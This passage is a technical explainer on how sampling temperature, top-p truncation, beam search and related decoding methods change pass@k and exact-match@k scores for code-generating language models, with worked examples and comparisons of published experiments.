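Nucleus sampling removes most of this junk. With top-p = 0.95 and T = 1.2, the right token has probability 0.99 at each step, so the nucleus contains nothing else. At T = 1.5 the right token has only 0.91, and the nucleus has to take in about 450 junk tokens to reach 0.95. The protection therefore fails, but at a higher temperature than without truncation. With the 100 extra tokens included, the scores on A and B are:

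| T | pass@1, no truncation | pass@10, no truncation | pass@1, top-p = 0.95 | pass@10, top-p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.477 | 0.558 | 0.471 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.407 | 0.806 | 0.450 | 0.826 |
| 1.2 | 0.166 | 0.685 | 0.449 | 0.887 |
| 1.5 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.053 |

Without truncation, the best of these temperatures for pass@10 is 1. With top-p = 0.95, the best is 1.2, and it gives a higher score than temperature 1 does without truncation. The best temperature therefore depends on top-p as well as k.

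Truncation can also remove correct routes, and the risk grows as top-p falls. With top-p = 0.85 and T = 1, B's wrong route has probability 0.9 and fills the nucleus alone, so the correct route's probability falls from 0.1 to zero. On A, the correct route's probability of 0.8 is less than 0.85, so both routes stay in the nucleus and their probabilities don't change. Even if the model makes no mistakes after choosing a route, pass@1 averaged over A and B is 0.40, and pass@k is 0.50 for both 10 and a million outputs.

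A token stays in the nucleus only if the tokens ranked above it have a total probability below p, and an output remains possible only if every one of its tokens stays in. As k grows, pass@k approaches the share of problems that have at least one correct output left:

$$\lim_{k \to \infty} \text{pass}@k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[p_i > 0]$$

Temperature also moves this ceiling, since it is usually applied before truncation. At top-p = 0.85, B's correct route returns once T exceeds about 1.27, because the wrong route's probability is then below 0.85. At top-p = 0.95, the correct route disappears once T drops below about 0.75, which is why pass@10 stays at 0.500 in the top row of the table. Someone who lowers the temperature and keeps the customary top-p = 0.95 may unknowingly make some problems impossible to solve.

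### The first sweeps, 2021 and 2022

Chen and colleagues measured pass@k for Codex on HumanEval over a range of temperatures, with top-p fixed at 0.95. For a 679-million-parameter model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. They used these two values to compare Codex models of different sizes. For models from outside OpenAI, they tried two or three temperatures and kept the best result. This favours those models slightly, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

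Austin, Odena and colleagues at Google found the same pattern on a different benchmark, MBPP, in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021). They tested a 137-billion-parameter general language model. Low temperatures solved the most problems with one output per problem, but higher temperatures had overtaken them by ten outputs. Beam search did worse than every temperature they tried. In their main experiment, which used 80 outputs per problem at T = 0.5, only one or two of the 80 programs were correct for many of the solved problems. This may explain why temperature mattered so much, since a moderate change in temperature can decide whether a problem with such a low success rate counts as solved.

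Unlike the previous two experiments, *PANGU-CODER* (Christopoulou, Lampouras and colleagues, 2022) varied top-p alongside temperature, using a code model built at Huawei and 50 outputs per HumanEval problem. Pass@1 was best when both settings were low, and pass@10 when both were high. For their final results, they used T = 0.2 and top-p = 0.4 for pass@1. For pass@10 and pass@100, they used top-p = 0.8, with T = 0.95 for the 317-million-parameter model and T = 0.65 for the 2.6-billion-parameter model.

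Christopoulou and colleagues point out that the pass@1 settings are effectively greedy decoding. T = 0.2 raises odds to the fifth power, so a token that was twice as likely as the runner-up becomes 32 times as likely. Top-p = 0.4 then keeps only the most likely token unless its probability is below 0.4, which requires at least three nearly tied tokens. They used greedy decoding to track the model during training because generating one deterministic output per problem takes much less compute than sampling 50.

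### Later sweeps, with stronger models

By 2024, the best temperatures found for large k were well above 1, at least for some models. *DOCE* (Li, Fernandes et al., 2024) sampled 50 outputs per problem from CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter code model trained to follow instructions, at top-p = 0.95 and temperatures from 0.2 to 1.8 or 2.0. Pass@50 peaked between T = 1.6 and 1.8 on HumanEval+ and MBPP+ (MBPP with more tests), and between 1.2 and 1.4 on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent competitive programming problems.

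The loss from high temperature at k = 1 varied by benchmark. On HumanEval+ at T = 1.6, a single sampled output was correct 30.2% of the time on average, against 39.0% for greedy decoding, while 50 outputs solved 76.2% of the problems. On LiveCodeBench at T = 1.2, a single sampled output did about as well as the greedy one (13.3% against 13.4%), and 50 outputs solved 44.1%, more than three times the greedy score.

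Li and colleagues conclude that harder tasks need lower temperatures. Program length may also contribute, since competition programs are longer and each additional token is another chance for an error. Li and colleagues also found that with two DeepSeek code models, temperatures above 1.2 made the software more likely to generate token IDs outside the vocabulary, so they kept those models at 1.2.

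Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024), in *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*, tested 13 temperatures from 0.0 to 1.2 at top-p = 0.95. Pass@k improved with temperature and then seemed to level off, and they chose 0.9. Their more useful observation is that, even at high temperatures, repeated outputs often differed only in small details of the code and shared the same mistaken idea.

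To test whether success depended mainly on the idea, they had GPT-4o-mini write five solution ideas for each of 75 LiveCodeBench problems, and then 25 programs for each idea. They had already excluded problems that the model always or never solved. With the idea fixed, success rates moved towards 0% or 100%, meaning that some ideas almost always led to working programs and others almost never did. This is close to the two-route example, where the choice of route determines whether the program works, although real problems have many routes and the choice takes more than one token.

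Raising the temperature can vary a program's overall approach, but it adds randomness to every token, including the many that should not change. Wang and colleagues instead prompted the model for observations about the problem, combined these into different plans, and generated a program from each. On LiveCodeBench this raised the pass@200 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 55.6% to 77.0%, though it lowered pass@1 for several models, a trade-off that raising the temperature also makes. These scores compare the methods at equal k, but a planned program took about 1,400 tokens and an ordinary one about 240. At equal token counts, planning scored higher only from about 10,000 tokens per problem.

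A test on mathematics supports the idea that early tokens matter most. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model trained only to predict text, on 120 problems from AIME, an American secondary-school competition. Standard sampling gave a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@16 of 30%. When they decoded the first 100 tokens greedily and sampled the rest, pass@1 barely changed but pass@16 fell, because all 16 outputs for a problem began with the same 100 tokens.

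For the danger of heat without truncation, the clearest figures come from a small grid. Basit, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *PennyCoder*, adapted Llama 3.1 8B to write programs for PennyLane, a quantum computing library, and ran it on 264 tasks at each combination of three temperatures and three values of top-p. They report one pass rate per combination, without stating k:

| | top-p = 0 | top-p = 0.5 | top-p = 1 |
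|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0 | 42.4% | 42.4% | 43.2% |
| T = 0.5 | 42.4% | 44.3% | 37.9% |
| T = 1 | 38.6% | 33.3% | 5.7% |

Sampling at T = 1 without truncation clearly hurts the score. It solved 15 tasks, against 88 at the same temperature with top-p = 0.5. The evidence that T = 0.5 with top-p = 0.5 is the best setting is much weaker. Basit and colleagues take its score as a sign that moderate randomness improves the output, but it solved 117 tasks, against 112 for greedy decoding. The grid also gives a rough measure of noise, because five of its settings should amount to greedy decoding: those with T = 0, and those with top-p = 0 if the software then keeps only the most probable token. Their scores range from 102 to 114 tasks, a wider gap than the one between the best setting and greedy decoding.

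### Why the best temperature differs between models

The same temperature can produce more varied samples from one model than from another. If training multiplied all of a model's raw scores by a constant c, sampling from the new model at temperature cT would be identical to sampling from the old one at T. A more confident model therefore needs a higher temperature to reach the same spread. This may partly explain why CodeLlama-7B-Instruct did best at temperatures of 1.6 to 1.8 on HumanEval+, while Codex did best at 0.8, though the two experiments also differ in benchmark, k and model size.

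However, training rarely just rescales the scores, and two kinds of training can make accuracy change with temperature in opposite directions. In *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for ten steps on a single maths problem without its answer, solely to lower the output entropy, which means making the next-token probabilities less spread out. Accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, rose from 53.0% to 78.8%. When they raised the temperature during testing, accuracy averaged over four mathematics benchmarks fell steadily for the entropy-minimised models, but often improved for models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers.

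Gao and colleagues suggest that entropy minimisation adds probability to tokens that were already likely, so greedy decoding becomes very effective and a higher temperature undoes the benefit. Reinforcement learning instead promotes some previously unlikely tokens. Many of these end up in the middle of the ranking, where they are sampled often only at a higher temperature. In terms of the two problems, entropy minimisation would leave a model with more problems like A, and reinforcement learning with more correct routes in second or third place. This fits the formula for a single token, in which a higher temperature raises the probability of tokens with below-average scores.

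The explanation is less well supported than the trends, which held across 16 training runs with different random seeds, because it is based on the distribution of raw scores over only 20 prompts. Gao and colleagues did not check whether the promoted tokens were the ones that led to correct answers. Their accuracy figures are averages over single outputs, so they apply to pass@1 and do not show what happens at large k. The figures do show that lowering the temperature is not always the best choice, even for one output. Hochlehnert and colleagues likewise found in a 2025 study of several models that higher temperatures could help at k = 1.

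A higher temperature doesn't always improve pass@k, even when k is large. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with reinforcement learning and measured the trained model's pass@256 on the 120 AIME problems at three temperatures, with top-p = 0.95. It was 58.3% at T = 0.4, 61.4% at T = 0.6 and 59.1% at T = 0.8. The lead at T = 0.6 is only three or four problems, so the curve is fairly flat and the sweep doesn't establish that 0.6 is the best setting. Still, based on the Codex results, one would have expected T = 0.8 to score clearly higher than the others at k = 256.

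Length is one plausible reason. The reinforcement-trained model's answers averaged about 6,500 tokens, while a HumanEval solution may take 100. If a single junk token ruined an answer, the chance of sampling one at each step would have to stay below about 0.01% for half of the long answers to avoid it. The real limit is surely looser, because a model that reasons at length can notice a mistake and go back. But with long outputs, raising the temperature still lowers the success rate of each sample more on every problem before it helps on the hard ones.

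Users of some commercial models cannot change the temperature or top-p. Wang and colleagues ran OpenAI's o1-mini at T = 1 and top-p = 1 because the company's interface allowed no other values.

### Sharpening whole outputs instead of tokens

Lowering the temperature sharpens each token choice separately. An alternative is to sharpen the distribution over complete outputs. For an exponent α greater than 1, the two distributions are

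$$P_{\text{token}}(y) = \prod_t \frac{P(y_t \mid \text{prefix})^{\alpha}}{\sum_v P(v \mid \text{prefix})^{\alpha}} \qquad P_{\text{whole}}(y) = \frac{P(y)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y'} P(y')^{\alpha}}$$

where the prefix is the prompt plus all the tokens so far. The left-hand formula is ordinary sampling at T = 1/α. The numerators agree, since the product of the token probabilities is P(y). The denominators differ: token sampling normalises at every step, using only the tokens available there, while the right-hand formula normalises once, over every output the model could produce.

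In Problem B, sharpening token by token and sharpening whole outputs can give the correct program very different probabilities. Suppose the correct route leads to exactly one program, with probability 0.1, while the wrong route's 0.9 is split evenly among 90 different programs with 0.01 each. With α = 2, token sampling (T = 0.5) weights the two routes by 0.1² and 0.9² at the first token, so it takes the correct route with probability 0.012. Sharpening whole outputs gives the correct program a weight of 0.1² = 0.01 and the wrong programs a total weight of 90 × 0.01² = 0.009, so the correct program's probability is 0.526.

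The advantage reverses when the correct answers are spread over many programs. Suppose that on problem A the correct route's 0.8 is split among 80 programs with probability 0.01 each, and the wrong route always gives the same program. Token sampling at T = 0.5 still succeeds with probability 0.941. Sharpening whole outputs gives the correct route a weight of 80 × 0.01² = 0.008 and the wrong route a weight of 0.2² = 0.04, so the success probability falls to 0.167. Sharpening whole outputs helps when individual correct outputs are more probable than individual wrong ones, which may not hold for code because the same algorithm can be written in many ways.

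Karan and Du introduced this approach for language models in 2025 and called it power sampling. Nobody can compute the sum over all possible outputs, so they used Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that start from one output, repeatedly propose changes to it, and accept or reject each change by a rule that in the long run produces outputs in the desired proportions. They reported accuracy on MATH-500 close to that of reinforcement learning, without any training.

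In October 2026 Zhang and colleagues repeated power sampling with α = 4, building each output in 16 blocks with 10 rounds of proposals per block. They compared it with standard sampling at T = 0.6 and top-p = 0.95, drawing eight outputs per problem with each method. On MATH-500, power sampling raised Qwen3-4B-Base's pass@1 from 71.1% to 73.5% and two other base models' by 2.6 and 3.5 points. The Qwen model scored 71.8% with greedy decoding, and its reinforcement-trained version scored 84.4%, so in this test the gain from power sampling was less than a fifth of the gain from training.

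Over the eight outputs, the order reversed. Standard sampling solved 408 of the 500 problems at least once (81.6%), and power sampling solved 400 (80.0%). Ten problems were solved only by standard sampling and two only by power sampling. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so the drop in pass@8 is likely but not certain. Zhang and colleagues attribute the higher pass@1 mainly to more reliable success on problems that standard sampling also solves. Sharpening whole outputs thus raised pass@1 and lowered pass@8, the same exchange that cooling makes on A and B, despite the different formula. Eight power-sampled outputs also take more computation than eight ordinary ones, because the sampler generates and discards many partial outputs.

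On the harder AIME problems, power sampling gave no consistent gain even at k = 1. On the 30 problems from 2025, it scored 13.8% with Qwen3-4B-Base, compared with 9.6% for standard sampling and 13.3% for greedy decoding. On the 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, it scored 10.0%, the same as standard sampling and below greedy decoding's 11.1%. The share of outputs without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. Zhang and colleagues capped every output at 8,192 tokens, and the result may depend partly on that limit.

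## What changes when the k outputs come from beam search?

Beam search builds its k outputs together instead of drawing them independently, and it keeps only the most probable partial outputs found so far. It solves a problem at k only if a correct output is kept to the end and ranks among the first k.

### How the search works

The search starts with one empty output. With beam width b, it repeats these steps:

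1. The model computes next-token probabilities for every partial output that the search has kept, of which there are at most b.
2. The search extends each partial output by every possible next token and scores each extension. The score is the sum of the logarithms of the token probabilities, which ranks outputs in the same order as their total probability.
3. The search keeps the b extensions with the highest scores and permanently discards the rest.
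4. An extension that ends with the end-of-output token is complete and stops growing.

The search stops when it has enough complete outputs or reaches a length limit. It then ranks the complete outputs and returns the top k. The evaluator chooses k, from 1 to b.

Each new token multiplies the total probability by a number no greater than 1, which puts long outputs at a disadvantage. Length normalisation compensates by dividing the score by a power of the output's length, t. Evans, Ganesh and Ardon (2026), in *Entropy-informed Decoding*, write it as

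$$\text{score}_\alpha(y) = \frac{1}{t^{\alpha}} \sum_{j=1}^{t} \log P(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

With α = 0 there is no correction for length. With α = 1 the score is the average log-probability per token. *Towards Better Code Generation* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this average to compare continuations of different lengths. For example, a 10-token output whose tokens each have probability 0.9 has a total probability of 0.35, and a 40-token output whose tokens each have probability 0.95 has a total probability of 0.13. The short output ranks first with α = 0 and the long one with α = 1.

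The length correction can also favor repetitive outputs. Suppose one output is a 20-token program in which each token has probability 0.9, and another is the same program followed by 200 tokens of repeated lines, each with probability 0.99. The second has a lower total probability (0.016 against 0.12) but a higher average log-probability per token, so it ranks first when α = 1.

### A two-step tree

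Suppose every output has two tokens. The first is `a` (probability 0.5), `b` (0.4) or `c` (0.1). After `a`, the second is `a1` (0.4), `a2` (0.3) or `a3` (0.3). After `b`, it is `b1` (0.9) or `b2` (0.1). After `c`, it is always `c1`.

Greedy decoding takes a and then a1, so it returns a-a1, which has a total probability of 0.20. A beam search of width 2 keeps both a and b after the first token. Of their five extensions, the two most probable are b-b1 at 0.36 and a-a1 at 0.20, so it returns those two in that order. The scores then depend on which output is correct:

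| Correct output | Greedy | Width 2, k = 1 | Width 2, k = 2 | One random draw | Two random draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a-a1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| b-b1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| a-a2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.28 |

If a-a1 is correct, widening the beam from 1 to 2 lowers the score at rank 1 from 1 to 0, because the wider search finds a more probable output that is wrong. A wider beam improves the first answer only when the more probable outputs are also correct.

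If a-a2 is correct, a beam search of width 2 never finds it, however often the evaluator repeats the search. Two random draws include it 28% of the time, and ten include it 80%. A beam search of width 4 returns a-a2, tied with a-a3 for third place.

A wider beam can lose a good output that a narrower one finds. Suppose the first token is still a (0.5) or b (0.4), but the best continuation of a now has probability 0.3, and b is followed by b1 or b2 with equal probability. Greedy decoding follows a to a partial output with probability 0.15. Beam search with width 2 drops that partial output because b-b1 and b-b2 each have probability 0.20. If the partial output from a then continues with certainty, greedy decoding ends with a complete output at 0.15. If b-b1 and b-b2 each have ten equally likely endings, the wider search ends with outputs at 0.02.

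The score can fall as k rises if an evaluator runs a separate beam search of width k for each k. It cannot fall if the evaluator takes the first k entries of one fixed list, or adds random draws to those already made, because earlier successes still count.

### Why the entries look alike

The outputs of a beam search are distinct token sequences, but they often differ only in small details. Suppose the model picks a wrong approach to a problem with probability 0.9 and the correct one with probability 0.1. It then makes three cosmetic choices, such as a variable name, each between two equally likely options. This gives eight versions of the wrong program with probability 0.1125 each and eight of the correct one with probability 0.0125 each. A beam search of width 8 keeps both approaches until the third cosmetic choice, then keeps only the eight versions of the wrong program.

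A width of 9 would include one correct version. With ten cosmetic choices instead of three, the search would need a width of 1,025. Each random draw would still have a 10% chance of success, so eight draws would solve the problem 57% of the time.

In *Measuring Code Efficiency Optimization Capabilities with ACEOB*, Pan, Shao and Lyu (2024) trained five small models to rewrite slow Python programs as faster ones. They measured how similar the outputs for one problem were using CodeBLEU, a version of BLEU that also takes syntax and data flow into account. The average similarity was 90.4 out of 100 with a beam width of 5 and 87.7 with a width of 10, so doubling the width added very little variety. With random sampling at T = 0.8, top-k = 50 and top-p = 0.95, the average was 12.3.

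CodeGen-350M's sampled outputs had an average similarity of only 3.4, but none of the programs Pan and colleagues submitted from this model passed the tests with any of the decoding rules they used.

The more varied outputs from sampling helped when there was a way to choose among them. Pan and colleagues added a filter that picked the one with the highest predicted efficiency from ten outputs. For their largest CodeT5 model, this raised the efficiency score (on a scale from 0 to 100) from 53.1 to 84.3 with sampling, but only from 55.0 to 66.1 with beam search. The filter selected for speed, not correctness, and the share of programs that passed the tests fell slightly with both methods.

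### What a beam-search score measures

With a fixed model and settings, beam search returns the same list every time, so each problem scores either 0 or 1 at a given k, and repeated runs add no information. The remaining statistical uncertainty comes from the choice of problems.

The unbiased estimator for random draws does not apply to beam search because it treats every set of k outputs as equally representative. If the only correct program in a list of ten is ranked first, the estimator gives a pass@1 of 0.1 and a pass@5 of 0.5, although the first program alone solves the problem.

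The first 10 outputs from a beam of width 100 also differ from the output of a beam of width 10. In the two-step tree, for example, width 2 returns b-b1 first, but width 1 returns a-a1. The wider search keeps partial outputs that a narrower one would discard, and some of these lead to outputs near the top of the final list.

"Pass@k with beam search" should therefore mean the share of problems where at least one of the first k outputs in a ranked list passes the tests. The label should include the beam width, the length normalisation and the stopping rule, for example "pass@10 from the first 10 outputs of a width-100 beam, α = 1". This score measures how highly the search ranks a correct program, not the chance that k random attempts include one.

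### Does beam search beat sampling?

Two early experiments seem to disagree about whether beam search beats sampling. When Austin and colleagues tested both on MBPP, beam search did worse than sampling at every temperature they tried, because its outputs often repeated lines of code endlessly. A year later, in *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation*, Su and Collier (2022) found that beam search beat nucleus sampling on HumanEval. With one output per problem, CodeGen-350M solved 14.6% of the problems using a beam width of 4, against 5.1% using nucleus sampling with p = 0.95. The larger CodeGen-2B solved 18.9% and 11.0%, respectively.

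The number of outputs explains part of the difference. Su and Collier measured only pass@1, where variety among outputs does not help, while Austin and colleagues compared the methods as the number of outputs grew. But k cannot explain all of the difference, because a looping program also fails at k = 1.

The comparison between beam search and sampling also depends on the sampling temperature. Su and Collier state the value of p for their nucleus sampling but no temperature, so they probably left it at 1, far above the 0.2 that worked best for a single Codex output. A beam search that beats sampling at T = 1 may therefore have little or no advantage over sampling at a low temperature.

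The third factor is whether the model tends to loop. Su and Collier found severe repetition when they used beam search to continue web pages with GPT-2-large, a general language model. On their diversity measure, where a low score means heavy repetition, beam search scored 4.0% and nucleus sampling 93.6%. Under a second language model, the average log-probability was −0.46 for the beam-search text and −2.88 for the nucleus-sampled text, so the repetitive text was far more probable. Each repeated line makes another repeat more likely, so a search for high probability will find loops if the model is prone to them.

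The two code experiments probably differed in this respect. Austin and colleagues trained their model on web documents, dialogue and Wikipedia, without specifically including source code files. They also noticed that some example programs in the prompt led to long, repetitive outputs even under random sampling. The CodeGen models were trained on much more code and only had to complete short functions. This explanation fits both results, but neither experiment tested it directly.

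### Newer comparisons at k = 1

Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Intent†Coding*, used a more suitable temperature for sampling. They compared greedy decoding, beam search of width 4 and nucleus sampling at T = 0.2 on three code models with about 7 billion parameters each. Besides HumanEval, they used their own benchmark, CodeConstraints. Each of its 100 hardest tasks combines four requirements, for example that a function must return a list of exactly 41 integers, none smaller than n. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved with one output, with top-p = 0.7 for nucleus sampling:

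| Benchmark | Model | Greedy | Beam, width 4 | Nucleus, T = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | CodeLlama | 31.1 | 34.2 | 31.3 |
| HumanEval | DeepSeek-Coder | 48.2 | 51.8 | 46.7 |
| HumanEval | Qwen2.5-Coder | 60.4 | 70.1 | 59.2 |
| CodeConstraints | CodeLlama | 31.0 | 18.0 | 35.7 |
| CodeConstraints | DeepSeek-Coder | 23.0 | 28.0 | 21.0 |
| CodeConstraints | Qwen2.5-Coder | 46.0 | 35.0 | 47.0 |

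On HumanEval, beam search still scores higher, but by only 9% to 18% in relative terms, whereas with CodeGen-350M it scored nearly three times as high as nucleus sampling. This supports the view that temperature accounted for much of the earlier gap. On CodeConstraints, beam search solves 13 and 11 fewer tasks than greedy decoding with two of the three models. Fang and colleagues observe that beam search tends to produce code less closely related to the request. A plausible reason is that the most probable program overall is often a common one that ignores an unusual requirement. In the two-step tree, this is the case where a-a1 is correct but the search prefers b-b1.

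He and colleagues made the widest comparison of beam search with greedy decoding, testing nine models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks. A beam width of 3 raised pass@1 by an average of 3.1 points on HumanEval+, 4.0 points on MBPP+ and 1.5 points on DevEval, a set of tasks from real code repositories. Beam search scored lower than greedy decoding in 4 of the 27 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest gain was on MBPP+, where the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, went from 9.5% to 21.2%.

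He and colleagues also compared DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B's failed HumanEval programs with the reference solutions to find out why greedy decoding fails. They found 46 points where the model's program went wrong. About 87% of these were at the start of a line, where a program might continue with "for" or "return". The right token was often the model's second or third choice. A beam width of 3 can keep such a token, but the token appears in the first answer only if the rest of the program is probable enough for the whole to score higher than the greedy version.

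At these points the output entropy was also much higher, with a median of 1.26 against 0.03 elsewhere. Two newer methods search only where the entropy is high. AdaDec, by He and colleagues, pauses when the entropy exceeds a threshold, tries the top three tokens, extends each by five more tokens and picks the one with the highest average log-probability. It paused at about 7% of steps. Its average gains over greedy decoding were 3.6, 7.6 and 4.5 points on the three benchmarks, each larger than the gain from ordinary beam search.

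The other method, EDEN (Evans and colleagues), varies the number of branches with the entropy, up to a maximum of five. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, EDEN solved 31.3% of HumanEval, compared with 28.8% for beam search of width 3 and 27.0% for both greedy decoding and nucleus sampling. Each figure has a 95% interval of about ±7 points, and EDEN's lead over beam search is about four problems, so HumanEval alone isn't enough to determine which method is better. On GSM8K the intervals are narrower, at about ±2.4 points, and beam search's lead over greedy decoding is clearer (81.5% against 73.5%). EDEN scored 80.5% on GSM8K with about half as many expansions as beam search.

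Evans and colleagues also prove, under several assumptions, that adapting the number of branches to the entropy finds more probable continuations than using a fixed number with the same total computation. The proof covers probability, not correctness, so it does not rule out losses like those on CodeConstraints.

The effect of beam width is less consistent. In tests by Pan and colleagues, the first output of their CodeT5-base model passed on 0.13% of problems with greedy decoding, 0.42% with width 5 and 0.85% with width 10. Two other CodeT5 models also improved with each increase in width, though none of the three reached 1%. On CodeConstraints, Fang and colleagues found that widening an ordinary beam gave only modest gains and could lower the score at larger widths.

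All these newer pass rates are for a single answer, so they do not show how the first 10 or 100 entries of a beam list compare with the same number of random draws. Near-duplicates should hurt beam search most in that comparison.

### Between searching and sampling

Several methods try to combine the distinct outputs of beam search with the variety of sampling. Diverse beam search, which Vijayakumar and colleagues proposed in 2016, divides the beam into groups and processes them in order at each step. A group loses points for choosing a token that earlier groups have already chosen at that step:

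$$\text{score}(v) = \log P(v \mid \text{prefix}) - \lambda \cdot (\text{number of earlier groups that chose } v)$$

In the earlier problem, the wrong approach has probability 0.9 and the correct one 0.1. If each group returns one output, the first group takes the wrong approach, and the second takes the correct one if λ is greater than ln(0.9/0.1), about 2.2. The cosmetic variants can then no longer push the correct approach out of the k outputs, because the second group has its own output.

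The penalty applies at every step, even where the groups should agree. Suppose λ = 2.3 and the first group has just chosen the right token, which has probability 0.85. If a wrong token has probability 0.15, the second group will choose it, because the penalty of 2.3 is larger than the right token's lead in log probability, ln(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.7.

In the tests by Evans and colleagues, diverse beam search of width 3 scored lower than ordinary beam search on both HumanEval (26.4% against 28.8%) and GSM8K (77.5% against 81.5%). The HumanEval gap is well within the noise. Both comparisons also use pass@1, whereas the diversity penalty is meant to improve the outputs after the first.

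Sampling without replacement keeps the random draws but rules out repeats. After each draw, the sampler removes that output from the distribution and rescales the remaining probabilities. In the two-step tree, the chance that two such draws include a-a2 is

$$0.15 + 0.15\left(\frac{0.20}{0.80} + \frac{0.15}{0.85} + \frac{0.36}{0.64} + \frac{0.04}{0.96} + \frac{0.10}{0.90}\right) \approx 0.32$$

The first term is the chance of drawing a-a2 on the first draw, and the other terms account for the cases where another output comes first. For comparison, the value is 0.28 for independent draws and 0 for a beam of width 2.

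Drawing without replacement never has a lower chance of success than drawing independently at the same k. Removing the repeats from k independent draws leaves a sample without replacement of at most k outputs, and adding more distinct outputs cannot lower the chance of success. The advantage is large when the model puts so much probability on a few outputs that independent draws often repeat, and small when almost every independent draw is new. Because the two kinds of draw give different scores, a pass@k from distinct draws needs its own label, and the unbiased estimator for independent draws does not apply to it.

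Stochastic beam search, which Kool, van Hoof and Welling introduced in 2019, samples without replacement in a single search. If we add independent Gumbel noise, a particular kind of random number, to the log-probability of every complete output, the k outputs with the largest sums are an exact sample without replacement. Listing every output is impossible, so the search assigns the noise step by step, such that the largest sum among the continuations of a partial output equals the sum for that partial output. An otherwise ordinary beam search of width k finds the k largest sums. Its outputs vary between runs, and a less probable output such as a-a2 always has some chance of appearing.

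*CrossBeam* (Shi, Dai and colleagues, 2022) ran a long search for short string-manipulation programs, building them from smaller pieces. In each round, a neural model proposed up to ten combinations of pieces to try for each operation. Normally the system sampled these combinations without replacement, using a tree of earlier samples to avoid repeats, until it had ten new results or had drawn 100 samples. Shi and colleagues also tested versions that used beam search or ordinary random sampling instead.

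Beam search and ordinary sampling were more efficient than sampling without replacement early on, when the system had tried few candidate programs. Beam search then stalled because it kept proposing combinations whose results the system already had. Ordinary sampling stalled less, and sampling without replacement solved the most tasks by the end of the 50,000-candidate budget. Similarly, the best temperature for pass@k tends to rise with k. The comparison is indirect because the model was choosing pieces of short programs in a specialised language, not writing whole programs. Shi and colleagues also counted a result as new only if it behaved differently on the example inputs, whereas two entries in a beam list need only differ in wording.

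## Why does exact match@k respond differently from pass@k?

Many programs can pass the same unit tests, but only one string equals the reference answer. Suppose a model can write ten correct programs for a problem, each with probability 0.03, and one of them is the reference. A random draw passes the tests with probability 0.30 and matches the reference with probability 0.03. With ten independent draws, pass@10 is 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97, while EM@10 is 1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26. EM@k would need about 117 draws to reach 0.97.

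The gap between pass@k and EM@k depends on how the model spreads its probability over correct answers. If it put all 0.30 of that probability on the reference, pass@10 would stay at 0.97 and EM@10 would rise to the same value. Variety among correct programs lowers EM@k but doesn't affect pass@k.

### The probability of the reference

For k independent draws, the expected EM@k is the average over problems of 1 − (1 − q_i)^k, where q_i is the probability that one random draw for problem i equals its reference r_i. The formula for pass@k is the same, with p_i in place of q_i, but q_i is much easier to compute. Because p_i is a sum over every correct program, which nobody can list, evaluators have to estimate it by sampling. The reference is one known sequence of tokens, so q_i is the product of its token probabilities.

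An evaluator can feed the prompt and the reference to the model together and get the probability of each reference token in a single pass, a procedure called teacher forcing. The formula then gives EM@k for any k without sampling, so the score has no sampling noise. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) checked this method on 250 Wikipedia passages by drawing 1,000 outputs for each from Pythia 6.9B. The observed chance of at least one match agreed with the calculated one.

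The same forward pass also gives the raw scores at every position, so the evaluator can recalculate q, the probability of sampling the exact reference, for any temperature or top-p. If each token of a 50-token reference has probability 0.9 at T = 1 and one other token has the remaining 0.1, q is 0.5% at T = 1 and 54% at T = 0.5. As with pass@k, lowering the temperature can reduce the score when the reference needs an unlikely token.

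The product of the token probabilities has to include the probability of the end-of-output token, or it will also count outputs that start with the reference and then continue. The product can still be slightly too low when the evaluator compares text, because different token sequences can spell the same string.

For beam search, the draws and their probabilities drop out of the formula. If rank_i is the reference's position in the returned list, or infinity if the list lacks it, then

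$$\text{EM@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\text{rank}_i \le k]$$

### Why short, nearly determined outputs favour beam search

A list of the k most probable outputs always includes the reference if its probability q is at least 1/k, because at most k outputs can be that probable. For example, a list of the ten most probable outputs always includes a reference with q = 0.1, while ten random draws include it only 65% of the time. If the reference ranks below k, the list never includes it, but random draws occasionally do. Beam search only approximates the list of the k most probable outputs.

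The near-duplicates that hurt beam search under pass@k can help it under exact match. In the earlier example of three cosmetic choices, suppose the approach with probability 0.9 is correct, so all eight of its versions are correct and each has probability 0.1125. Seven of the eight are redundant for pass@k, but any of them might be the reference for exact match, and a beam of width 8 returns them all. Eight random draws include the reference only 62% of the time. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) treats the lack of variety as an advantage when the aim is to recover a particular text.

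Longer outputs are harder for random draws to match because every token multiplies in another factor. If each reference token has probability 0.9, the scores are:

| Reference length | q | EM@10, random draws | EM@100, random draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 tokens | 0.53 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50 tokens | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 100 tokens | 0.00003 | 0.0003 | 0.003 |

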